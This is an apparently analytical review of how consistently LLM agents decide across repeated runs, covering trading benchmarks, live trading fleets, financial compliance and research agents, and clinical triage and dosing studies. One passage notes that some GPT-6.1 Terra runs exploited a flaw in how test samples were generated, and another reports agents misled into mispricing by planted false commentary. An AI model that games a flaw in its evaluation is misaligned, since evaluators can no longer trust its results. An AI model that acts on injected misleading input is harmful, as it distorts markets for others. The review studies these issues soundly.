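In Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, an earlier purchase can affect later decisions because each prompt lists the agent's holdings and how much they have gained. After every fifth trading day, the agent chooses among 56 large US stocks, and it can own at most ten at once. Wang tested six models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The main analysis covers 91 runs.

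Two runs of the same model over the same period, with different random seeds, differed in return by an average of 5.2 percentage points. In 2026, the best and worst models' average returns differed by 8.7 points. Wang concludes that a single run is not enough to rank most of these models.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger than those two numbers suggest, because 8.7 is the gap between the best and worst of six models, while 5.2 is the average gap between two runs. If returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.6. The best and worst of six equally good models, with one run each, would then differ by about 12 points by luck alone. Three of the six models' results were averaged over several runs, which lowers that figure, but 8.7 points is still not clearly more than chance would produce. Llama came last, with an average of −0.6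 percent, only because one of its three runs lost 7.9 percent, while the other two gained 2.7 and 3.4 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who runs one agent five times and publishes the best result. With a standard deviation of 4.6 points, that result would typically be about 5 points above the agent's true average.

The inputs differed between some of these runs. Wang tested the agents on each period both "named", with real company names and dates, and "blind", with aliases such as S01 in place of stock symbols. The seed determined the aliases, so blind runs with different seeds showed the model the same market under different labels. Wang lists the return of every run, so named and blind runs can be analyzed separately.

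| Runs compared | Pairs | Average gap in return |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, different seeds (different aliases) | 27 | 6.2 points |
| Blind, same seed (same aliases) | 12 | 6.4 points |
| Named, different seeds | 27 | 4.3 points |
| Named, same seed | 12 | 4.5 points |

Blind runs differed about as much when the aliases stayed the same as when they changed, so relabelling the stocks does not explain the variation. The same-seed runs were not exact repeats, because Wang changed the code slightly between some of them. The cleanest comparison uses named runs on a single version of the code, which exist for two models. Over 18 pairs, the average gap was 3.8 points, with 5.1 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Runs with identical starting inputs therefore do vary in this benchmark, but probably by somewhat less than the headline figure of 5.2 points.

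Llama may be an exception. In each of the three periods, its blind runs made one trade with seed 0 and five with seed 1, as one would expect if it responded more to the labels than to the market.

Some features of an agent's behaviour were much steadier than its return. GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs in 2026 returned from 1.5 to 16.1 percent, but their market betas were all between 0.34 and 0.37. A beta of 0.35 means the portfolio tends to move by 0.35 percent when the market moves by 1 percent. The model took similar market risk each time but bought different stocks at different times. Across all the models, Wang found that the trades did no better than trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same days. The differences between runs therefore look mostly like luck, and averaging more runs would mainly give a better measure of how much market risk the agent takes.

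### Repeating a compliance decision

Consistency is easier to judge on cases with a fixed set of answers than from returns, which depend on prices as well as choices. The March 2026 version of Khatchadourian's study reports more than 4,700 runs by seven models at temperature zero, on three sets of 50 invented cases. The agents chose whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate alerts about suspicious payments; approve, reject or modify trades in a portfolio; and fix, escalate or quarantine errors in financial data. Khatchadourian concluded that small models repeated their decisions almost perfectly but were usually wrong, while larger models varied more.

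A later revision keeps 2,957 runs on two of the tasks and drops the portfolio task because the totals and labels in its cases were inconsistent. The table shows the five models that completed both remaining tasks, with accuracy figures from the March version. A case counts as repeated only if every run gave the same result.

| Model | Alerts: same decision | Alerts: same tools in same order | Alerts: correct | Data errors: same decision | Data errors: same tools in same order | Data errors: correct |
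|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38% | 94% | 94% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86% | 92% | 35% | 84% | 74% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52% | 94% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33% | 84% | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72% | 44% | 69% | 64% | 20% | 24% |

Qwen was consistent across runs largely because it chose "investigate" for 76 percent of the alerts, although that was the right answer for only 20 percent. A program that dismissed every alert would be perfectly consistent and right half the time, which is more often than five of the seven models were.

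The trade-off between consistency and accuracy appears only on the alerts, where Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more accurate and less consistent than the small models. On the data errors, the two small models were the most accurate of the five. The March version reports no detectable correlation between consistency and accuracy across all tasks, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate correlation in either direction. The revision omits this calculation.

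The run counts suggest that the small models, which ran on local machines, attempted each case eight times and the commercial models only three. Eight runs are less likely to be unanimous than three, so the consistency scores in the table probably understate how repeatable the small models were. The software also assigned a default decision when it could not find one in a reply, so several unreadable replies could count as agreement.

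Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 82 percent of alerts but its sequence of tools on only 44 percent, so it often reached the same decision by different routes. gpt-oss-20b repeated its sequence of tools on 92 percent of alerts but its decision on only 86 percent, so on at least 6 percent it used the same tools in every run and reached different decisions. An examiner who replays only the tool calls would miss those cases.

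Repeated runs on enough cases can measure the average accuracy of an agent whose decisions vary, as precisely as a firm is willing to pay for. The March version therefore goes too far in advising firms to put repeatability first on the grounds that nobody can validate such an agent's accuracy. Repeated runs cannot, however, guarantee that a particular decision will come out the same when an examiner asks to see it again. The revision presents replay mainly as a way for developers to find and investigate differences.

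### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Financial firms also use agents for research that ends in a conclusion. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often an agent reverses its conclusion when it analyses the same data again. Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight series that might predict them. It could write code and try different models, using up to 40 calls, and then had to say whether its forecast would beat the historical average. Liu knew the right answer from having generated the data. In some samples one of the eight series had a weak effect on returns, and in the others none of them did.

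Liu gave each agent 40 of these samples three times, 20 with a weak predictor and 20 without one.

| Model | Chance that two runs disagree | Share of variance between runs | Positive conclusions when there was nothing to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 26% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 41% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 47% | – | 35% |

The last column comes from single runs on a larger set of 110 samples. Qwen's disagreement figure follows from how often its three runs were unanimous, which was 45 percent of the time without a predictor and 15 percent with one. Two coin tosses disagree 50 percent of the time, so Qwen's conclusions on these samples were close to random.

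Nearly half of the variance in GPT-6.1 Terra's conclusions came from rerunning the same sample, and the rest came from differences between samples. GPT-6.1 Sol contradicted itself only slightly more often than Claude Opus 5.5, but reruns accounted for a much larger share of its variance because its conclusions varied less from one sample to another. The ranking of the three commercial models is uncertain because it is based on only 40 samples with three runs each.

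Agreement between runs did not protect against false discoveries. Claude's three runs all agreed on 80 percent of the samples without a predictor, yet it reported a successful forecast in about a third of such samples. A standard statistical test, corrected for trying several predictors, reported one in 8 percent. Some random series resemble a real predictor over 700 months by chance, and the same accidental pattern appears in every run, so detecting this kind of error requires new data rather than another run.

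A single sentence in the instructions changed the conclusions a great deal. On a related set of 160 samples, Liu told the agents either that earlier research had found a real signal or that one was very unlikely. Positive conclusions rose from 32 percent under the sceptical sentence to 61 percent under the optimistic one for Claude, from 19 to 59 percent for Sol, and from 34 to 87 percent for Terra. (Some of Terra's models exploited a flaw in how Liu had generated these samples, but a worst-case correction still leaves a gap of 42 points.)

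Studies with real market data have found similar disagreement. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses AI agents to repeat an earlier experiment in which many human research teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. Like the human teams, the agents reached different results from one another. The differences remained after other AI agents reviewed their papers, and where results did converge, the agents seemed to be imitating example papers. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses agents to reanalyse published studies, but analyses each study only once and acknowledges that its results might change if other agents repeated the work.

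### Writing the rule once

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model write a program to make daily trading decisions instead of making them itself. The model reads a description of a strategy and turns it into a short function, for example a rule to hold Bitcoin whenever its 20-day average price is above its 50-day average, and cash otherwise. Ordinary software then runs the function on each day's prices. The function returns the same decision every time it is given the same prices, so chance can affect only how the model writes the function.

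The study used 633 strategies collected from sources such as brokers' reports and academic papers, and another 270 generated at three levels of difficulty. Six models wrote each program five times and repeated the 270 generated strategies at a second temperature, producing 35,190 programs in total. The software tested every program on two cryptocurrencies and five US stocks from 2021 to 2025. More than 96 percent of the programs for the collected strategies ran successfully.

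The main evidence of stability is that average results hardly changed between temperatures of zero and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return, usually minus the return on cash, divided by how much the return fluctuates. Each model's overall average Sharpe ratio was about 0.4 to 0.6 and differed by less than 0.008 between the two temperatures.

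Such stable averages do not show that two runs write the same rule. Each one combines 1,350 programs (270 strategies with five runs each). Suppose that rewriting a program typically changed its Sharpe ratio by 0.1, about a fifth of the average. If those changes were independent, two averages of 1,350 programs would still typically differ by only:

0.1 × √2 / √1,350 = 0.004

The results by difficulty suggest that the rules did vary when the request was incomplete. At the easiest level, where requests specified every condition, no model's average changed by more than 0.002 between temperatures. The largest change was 0.028 at the middle level, where requests left out details such as thresholds and the number of days to average over, and 0.029 at the hardest level, where requests gave only a goal. Either temperature had a real effect on these harder requests, or programs written for the same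 request differed considerably.

The evidence for the collected strategies is more direct. The spread in results between five programs for the same strategy was typically about a tenth of the spread between different strategies. Most rewrites therefore performed similarly, although two programs can have the same Sharpe ratio and still trade on different days. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with direct trading, where they say differences between runs often exceed differences between models. But the first comparison is against differences between strategies and the second is against differences between models, and strategies can differ far more than models do. The strategies were also tested on seven assets over five years, while direct trading was tested on one asset over one year. A fair test would have each model write a Bitcoin rule several times and compare the resulting positions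 day by day with those from its direct trading in 2025.

Even if the rules vary between runs, a model that writes one as code introduces the variation only once, before any money moves, and people can read, test and keep the program. A model could also turn the airline's policy into code to handle much of the refund desk's work, and a reviewer could catch a mistake such as the misread 30-day limit. If nobody catches it, the program will be consistently wrong. Fixed code also suits only decisions that someone can specify in advance. For example, a rule based on moving averages doesn't respond to a fraud investigation until the price changes.

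Code can also set just one part of a decision. Wang found that a prompt instruction to hold at least 30 percent cash in uncertain or risky markets lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average share in stocks by 30 percentage points. The share fell in all six pairs of runs, but the model's choice of stocks did not improve. Wang recommends setting such limits in the account as well as in the prompt, so that they apply even if the model does not follow the prompt.

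For research, Liu suggests letting the agent build the forecast, then evaluating it with a test chosen in advance on data the agent has not seen. When one such test was applied to the commercial agents' forecasts, it indicated success in no more than 5 percent of the samples without a predictor. However, it detected only 25 to 28 percent of the strongest real predictors, while the agents' own verdicts had detected 57 to 84 percent but with many more false discoveries. Two runs of the agent may still submit different forecasts, although the test always gives the same result for the same forecast.

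## Trading agents in production

When agents trade real money, their orders affect the market, which doesn't happen in a backtest on recorded prices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents that traded at live prices between February and August 2026. The researchers work for DX Research Group, the laboratory that built and ran both fleets, so they are reporting on their own product. They do report heavy losses and list three of their earlier findings that they had to retract. Anyone can inspect the first fleet's trades on a public blockchain, but the second fleet's raw records are private.

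### Two fleets

The first fleet traded for 21 days. Owners put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts. A separate copy of the same agent, built on Qwen3-235B at a temperature of 0.6, ran each one. About every five minutes, the agent bought or sold one of 12 memecoins (tokens that usually refer to a joke and have no business behind them) or did nothing. Owners could write instructions and adjust five sliders, such as trade size and appetite for risk, but only the agent could choose the trades. Each trade cost 2.3 percent in fees. The owner of the median account got back 49 percent of what they had put in, and 16.2 percent of accounts made a profit.

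The second fleet had more than 500 user-created agents, with about 100 active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling, usually with borrowed money. A few users risked real money, but most accounts started with a simulated $10,000. By late July the fleet had lost $217,000, most of it simulated. The simulation filled every order at the live market price, which makes the results look better than they should, because large orders usually get a worse price.

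A fleet can reveal problems that a backtest leaves out. In one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective automatic exit orders. One agent ran 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Thousands of decisions also reveal habits. Across 6,400 closed positions in the second fleet, agents typically borrowed to multiply their bets by five whether the market was calm or volatile, and this consistency cost them money. Losses forced 0.7 percent of positions to close early in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3 percent in the most volatile sixth. Most of these positions were simulated, and the real exchange would have closed losing ones sooner.

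A live fleet cannot trade the same day twice. If two accounts end far apart, their owners may have chosen different slider settings, written different instructions or started with different amounts, and the agents may have acted at different minutes. A backtest can hold all of these fixed and measure the variation that remains.

### Replaying captured decisions

To get repeated runs from production data, Barton and colleagues saved 416 situations that the second fleet had faced over seven days, with the full context each agent had received, and gave them to three models. In one version of the test, they removed the option to do nothing and presented each of 280 cases three times at a temperature of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 percent of cases. Two Qwen3.7 models, the kind that ran most of the fleet, changed theirs in about 90 to 95 percent.

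These figures count a case as changed if any of the three runs differed, so they rise with the number of runs. A model that picks its most common action 86.5 percent of the time in every case, and a single alternative otherwise, would change its choice in 23 percent of cases with two runs, 35 percent with three and 77 percent with ten. The chance that two runs disagree does not depend on the number of runs. When three runs are not unanimous, two or three of the possible pairs disagree, so the chance that a pair disagrees is between 23 and 35 percent for Claude and between 60 and 95 percent for the Qwen models.

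The test also made agreement harder by not letting agents do nothing. The fleet's 231,638 turns produced only 14,596 completed orders, about six per hundred turns, so the agents usually did nothing. If the test had allowed that, the runs would probably have agreed far more often, though mostly on not trading. The test measures only whether an agent that is going to trade makes the same trade again. It also stops after one decision, so it doesn't capture how early trades affect later ones (path dependence).

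The changed choices did not perform worse. Barton and colleagues ranked each chosen trade against the alternatives by how it later turned out, on a scale where random picking scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.486 to 0.508 across the repeats. In the main test, where models could choose not to trade, all three fell short of the best available result by an average of 2.63 to 2.64 percent. Claude's choices were steadier than Qwen's but earned no more, and running the test cost $203.61 with Claude, about 25 times the $8.25 it cost with Qwen.

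Barton and colleagues add that the owners' strategies were loose enough for more than one trade to fit. But the scores near 0.5 are enough to explain the result. If an agent picks no better than chance, replacing one pick with another makes no difference on average. The replay therefore cannot show whether inconsistency would hurt an agent with some skill, and it has little bearing on tasks that have a right answer, such as applying a refund policy.

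### Equal averages and unequal accounts

Even when the average cost is zero, individual owners can get very different results. Suppose two owners give their agents the same strategy, and each agent opens a $5,000 position, a typical size in the second fleet. One agent bets that a token will rise and the other that it will fall. If the price rises 4 percent, one owner gains $200 and the other loses $200, for an average of zero.

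Nor do such differences cancel out over time. If each position's result has a standard deviation of σ dollars, and the two agents choose independently, then after n positions:

standard deviation of the gap between the accounts = σ × √(2n)

If σ is $200, the gap between the two agents' balances has a standard deviation of $283 after one position and about $2,800 after a hundred. Over the same period, the standard deviation of the gap in their average result per position falls from $283 to $28. A researcher who compares only averages will therefore see the agents become more alike, even though the gap between their owners' balances tends to grow.

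### How far apart identical agents end up

Barton and colleagues ran a control comparison between groups of agents with byte-identical prompt templates, and profits still differed by about $3,500. They now treat any smaller difference in profit between two prompt designs as noise. They do not report the number of agents in each group, so readers can infer little from this figure about a single account. The figure also comes from only one comparison, and another with identical templates might produce a larger difference.

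Similarly, in three pairs of agents with identical instructions but schedules 15 minutes apart, one agent made money and the other lost it (−$88 and +$21, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75). The agents in each pair saw slightly different prices, so the gaps combine the effect of the delay with ordinary run-to-run variation. The distinction hardly matters to an owner, who would not expect a 15-minute difference to decide the result.

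Infinite Ascent, a separate company, measured the spread between copies more fully in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each to trade at live US stock prices for seven trading days in October. Forty of the agents worked in isolation, ten copies of each of four models, all with the same brief and tools. The standard deviation of returns among the ten copies was 0.74 percentage points for Opus 5.5, 0.79 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.85 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.11 for Grok 4.6. If returns follow a bell curve, two copies typically ended $800 to $1,000 apart with the first three models and about $3,500 apart with Grok. The copies did not all start work at the same minute, so timing may again explain some of the spread. Sol's spread would probably have been wider if its agents had not kept most of their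 money in the same index fund.

Gaps of this kind are easily mistaken for skill. Two of the three findings that Barton and colleagues retracted had identified one type of agent as the only profitable one, and neither held up when they checked which days each group had traded. Positions opened on the same day are related. Error bars calculated without accounting for this were about 2.5 times too narrow, so each position provided only about a sixth as much information as it seemed to.

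### When copies make the same trade

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the first fleet's 3,454 active accounts bought a token named FEET within one hour. By comparison, the whole fleet averaged about 600 transactions an hour across all its tokens. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the first fleet, notes that the agents could not communicate. However, they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. The researchers do not isolate a cause, but think the shared model and prompt structure probably amplified the rush.

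Some of their other evidence of crowding is weaker. They counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. But the fleet averaged at least eight transactions per token every ten minutes, so a busy spell could produce ten sales without unusual crowding. Accounts also came to hold more similar sets of tokens over the three weeks, but that may be partly because the event's rules periodically eliminated the weakest token, leaving fewer to choose from.

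The second fleet shows more clearly how a shared prompt steers many agents at once. Its prompt listed the three tokens with the largest recent gains. Agents bought the third-ranked token about 1.75 times as often as would be expected from the tokens just below the cutoff. Those tokens were in much the same market position, so the difference came from the third token's appearing on the list.

Different models can also make the same trading calls. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) prompted Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US stocks, most of them in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent after a fall. If the models had chosen independently, each at its own overall rate of buy calls, they would have been unanimous about 65 percent of the time. These figures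 exclude "hold" answers, so they understate how often the models disagreed.

### Unpredictable alone, correlated together

Thousands of copies of an agent can crowd into the same trade even if each copy's choice varies from run to run, because the same market news raises or lowers the probability of buying for all of them. Suppose that during the FEET rush each account had an independent 45 percent chance of buying. Two copies would then have made different choices 49.5 percent of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses differ. Yet about 1,554 of the 3,454 accounts would have bought, with a standard deviation of only 29. If the chance had been 1 percent in a quieter hour, there would have been about 35 buyers.

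Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. If N agents act with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, then:

variance of the average action = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part comes from each agent's own randomness and shrinks toward zero as the fleet grows, while the second does not depend on N. If each agent has a 45 percent chance of buying in one hour out of ten and a 1 percent chance in the other nine, ρ is about 0.34. The share of accounts buying then has an hour-to-hour standard deviation of 13 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 3,454 independent agents with the same average rate.

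Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 simulated market scenarios and measured the part of each trade that did not depend on the gap between the price and the asset's true value. This part was more strongly correlated between more capable models. They averaged five answers per scenario before calculating the correlations, which removes much of the run-to-run variation, so correlations between single decisions would be lower than the ones they report.

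The correlation can make prices more or less accurate. In a simulated market, agents with accurate information brought the price closer to the asset's true value. When every agent also received false commentary saying the asset was worth 25 to 30 percent less than stated and advising them to trade on the lower figure, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

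The October experiment, which used current models and live prices, found the same mix of similarity and difference. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chip maker TSMC, including the ten that worked in isolation, and five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Their portfolios still differed: excluding the index fund, two isolated Opus accounts had on average only 18 percent of their money in the same holdings. With DeepSeek, this overlap was 14 percent in isolation and 30 to 40 percent in the groups that could communicate. Fayaz and colleagues conclude that a test of whether agents copy one another needs a group that cannot communicate, for the same reason that a test of rewording needs a rerun baseline.

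Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Even without copying each other, agents are likely to crowd into the same trades if they all have the same information and the same model. Ren and colleagues also found no study that had applied the standard measures of market herding to live trading by agents.

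Making each agent repeatable could make crowding worse. If an agent has a 45 percent chance of buying and a 55 percent chance of doing nothing, setting the temperature to zero would make every identical copy do nothing. A small rise in momentum could then make all 3,454 buy at once. Accounts in the first fleet had different sliders, holdings and instructions. Barton and colleagues credit these differences for 92.9 percent of trades falling in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. A single sale among 400 purchases would meet that definition, so the figure does not show that buying and selling were close to balanced.

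## Repeated clinical cases

A hospital cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so researchers repeat written cases. Most of these studies ask a chatbot for a single answer, such as where to send a patient or what dose to give. A few test agents that search a patient's records and write orders over several steps. Results from single answers don't carry over to agents, because an agent that gives consistent advice on a complete written case may still fail to place the order, or find different facts from run to run when it searches the records itself.

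### Triage, treatment and dose

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, submitted 50 invented cases, half of them emergencies, three times each to six commercial chatbots. They wrote in Chinese and used the ordinary web interfaces with default settings. Two urologists classified each reply as advising the patient to go to the emergency department now, book a clinic visit, or stay at home. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement that works for more than two runs.

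| Model | All three runs agree | Kappa | Emergencies missed at least once (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu | 96% | 0.96 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 92% | 0.92 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0.89 | 0 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 84% | 0.83 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 0.76 | 3 |

Every disagreement between runs in this test changes where the patient goes, so care would have varied in 4 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Most of the changes were between the clinic and home. Claude never sent a non-emergency to the emergency department, so at least 8 of its 11 inconsistent cases were of this less serious kind. More seriously, it gave non-emergency advice in 5 of its 75 runs on emergencies. Those runs were spread over three cases, so at least two of the three patients would have received the right advice on another run. One emergency case described a patient with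 diabetes who had a low fever and a numb, swollen perineum. These symptoms can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that needs surgery within a day. In at least one run, Claude advised a routine clinic visit "today or tomorrow".

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 pairs of replies from each of three models to questions about lung disease. Replies differed in a clinically important way in 6 percent of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15 percent for Grok 4.1. Major changes in triage advice were rarer, at 1.3, 3.3 and 5.3 percent. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports major triage changes in 1, 2 and 4 of 30 pairs for ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao. With so few pairs, Doubao's true rate could be from about 5 to 30 percent.

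Decisions change much more often when the case is a close call. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025), Landon, Savage and colleagues wrote four hospital cases on which doctors are known to differ. In one, a patient with heart failure had a haemoglobin of 6.9, just below the usual threshold of 7 for a blood transfusion. The others asked whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleed, whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test had worsened slightly, and whether to cover a gap in blood-thinning treatment around a procedure. Six models answered each case five times in March and April 2025.

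In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, the decision changed at least once between runs. Averaged over all 24, two runs of the same model on the same case gave opposite advice 25 percent of the time. OpenEvidence, a product trained on medical literature, was the only model that gave the same advice in every run of each case. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharge in all five runs but misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury each time.

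*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on the records of 30 real patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. The model recommended further treatment for each patient in three sessions on different days, with German, European and American guidelines to consult. The recommendations from all three sessions matched in 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline (68 percent).

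That figure does not separate a change of treatment from a change of detail, such as how long chemotherapy should last, but the comparison with the German guidelines partly does. Of 90 runs, 9 departed from the guideline in a detail and 14 in the main treatment, with as many recommending too much as too little. Each patient had three runs, and 14 is not a multiple of three, so for at least one patient the main treatment must have departed from the guideline in some runs but not in others. Agreement was lowest for bowel cancer, where the guidelines often leave doctors a choice between chemotherapy and observation.

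Recommended drug doses can differ greatly between runs. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots on antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney injury. One user asked each chatbot the same questions three times. The highest recommended daily dose ranged from equal to the lowest to 11 times the lowest. Two runs gave the same recommendation 75 percent of the time for OpenEvidence, 17 percent for ChatGPT and 8 percent for Claude.

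Some of that variation is harmless, because experts also recommend ranges for such patients. But in one run, Claude suggested 32 to 40 milligrams of meropenem per kilogram a day for a two-year-old, while the researchers' reading of the literature supported 80 to 120. The ranking of the chatbots is weak evidence, because the tests date from mid-2025 and only one user repeated the questions for each chatbot. Still, OpenEvidence was the most consistent in both this study and the one by Landon and colleagues, perhaps because it relies on published sources.

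Some studies find little variation. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini each gave the same diagnosis on every repeat of 52 invented cases. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, each of five models gave the same answer in all three runs on 85 to 100 percent of about 60 cases. The choice of cases probably explains much of why these results differ from those of Landon and colleagues, who looked for decisions without a settled answer.

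A finding of consistency applies only to the version tested. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that the suggested answers stayed the same when researchers preparing the trial of AI advice for doctors repeated their prompt up to August 2023. When they repeated it in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a heart stress test within two to three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

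### Patients near the line

Suppose a hospital's triage model gives each patient an urgency score from 0 to 100, and the hospital sends everyone who scores 50 or more to the emergency department. The same patient's score varies between runs, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.

| Patient's average score | Chance of going to the emergency department | Chance that two runs differ |
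|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 45 | 16% | 27% |
| 49 | 42% | 49% |
| 51 | 58% | 49% |
| 55 | 84% | 27% |
| 70 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The score is equally noisy for every patient, but the noise changes the decision only for those near the threshold. If 90 of 100 patients have average scores of 30 or 70 and the other 10 average 51, two runs agree on 95 percent of patients. For the 10 near the threshold, the decision is nearly random.

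A different model might give a stray answer 2.5 percent of the time for every patient, however clear the case, and it would also agree with itself 95 percent of the time. Kappa would not distinguish the two models either, since it is an average over patients. But the models need different precautions. With the first, a nurse could check the patients who score between 40 and 60. The second would turn away one clear emergency in 40, and the nurse could not tell from the scores which one.

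*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the first pattern in real data, though in depression screening rather than triage. A GPT model read 2,258 students' answers to other questionnaires and estimated the probability that each student would score above the cutoff on a depression scale. It did this ten times per student at a temperature of 0.1, and a probability of 0.5 or more counted as positive.

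| Distance of the student's median estimate from 0.5 | Students | Result changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 47 | 100% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 129 | 91% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 585 | 54% |
| 0.20 or more | 1,497 | 3% |

Overall, the result changed for 24 percent of students. The average vote margin, which is 1 when all ten runs agree, was 0.885. This average doesn't show that the result always depended on the run for 47 students. The pattern is partly built into the method, because the researchers measured distance from the threshold using the same ten estimates, and estimates that centre on 0.5 will almost inevitably fall on both sides of it. The 3 percent rate among clear cases is more informative, since stray answers could have made it much higher.

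A Gemini model changed its result for only 1.5 percent of the same students, and no student's median estimate was within 0.05 of the threshold. Gemini was steadier because it rarely gave a mid-range estimate, but the two models were almost equally accurate in the main single run, at 77.4 and 77.5 percent.

### The worst of several answers

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, tests for occasional very bad replies with a measure called worst-at-k. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and a reply's score depends on which criteria it meets. Worst-at-k is the expected score of the worst of k replies to the same conversation.

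To estimate it, a tester collects n replies and averages the lowest score in every possible group of k. If s₁ is the lowest of the n scores, s₂ the next lowest and so on, then:

worst-at-k = [s₁ × C(n − 1, k − 1) + s₂ × C(n − 2, k − 1) + …] / C(n, k)

The sum stops when fewer than k replies remain. Suppose five replies to a worried parent score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the last one omits a warning sign.

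| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-at-k | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

At k = 1, worst-at-k is the ordinary average. If every reply scored either 1 or 0, worst-at-k would equal pass^k, because the worst of k replies scores 1 only when all of them do.

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, even though the best models' average scores had doubled within a year. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) also measures worst-at-k, the lowest score among k replies to the same case, using ten replies to each of 60 cases from a different test. By k = 10, the score had fallen by about a third for MedGPT, a medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Claude-3.7 scored below 0.1. Worst-at-k results for 2026 models are hard to find,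 so it is unclear from these figures whether the gap between average and worst-case scores has narrowed.

Some of the decline in worst-at-k scores comes from inconsistent grading rather than from the model. If a grader's scores for identical replies had a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of ten would average about 0.08 below the mean, a fall of 13 percent for a model that averages 0.6. That is much smaller than a decline of two-thirds, but it would be a fair share of a decline of one-third. Worst-at-10 is also the expected quality of the worst reply when ten patients ask the same question, whereas a single patient who asks once can expect a reply of average quality.

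### Agents that search records and write orders

Evidence on clinical agents is limited. Only *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the orders that agents place across repeated runs of the same task, and it tests two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits. The 50 tasks came from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, and included recording a blood pressure, referring a patient to a surgeon, and ordering magnesium if the patient's last magnesium test was recent and the result was low. Each agent attempted every task five times at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7.

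The table covers only tasks on which the agent placed an order in at least one run.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing from some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Chance that two runs' orders differ | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

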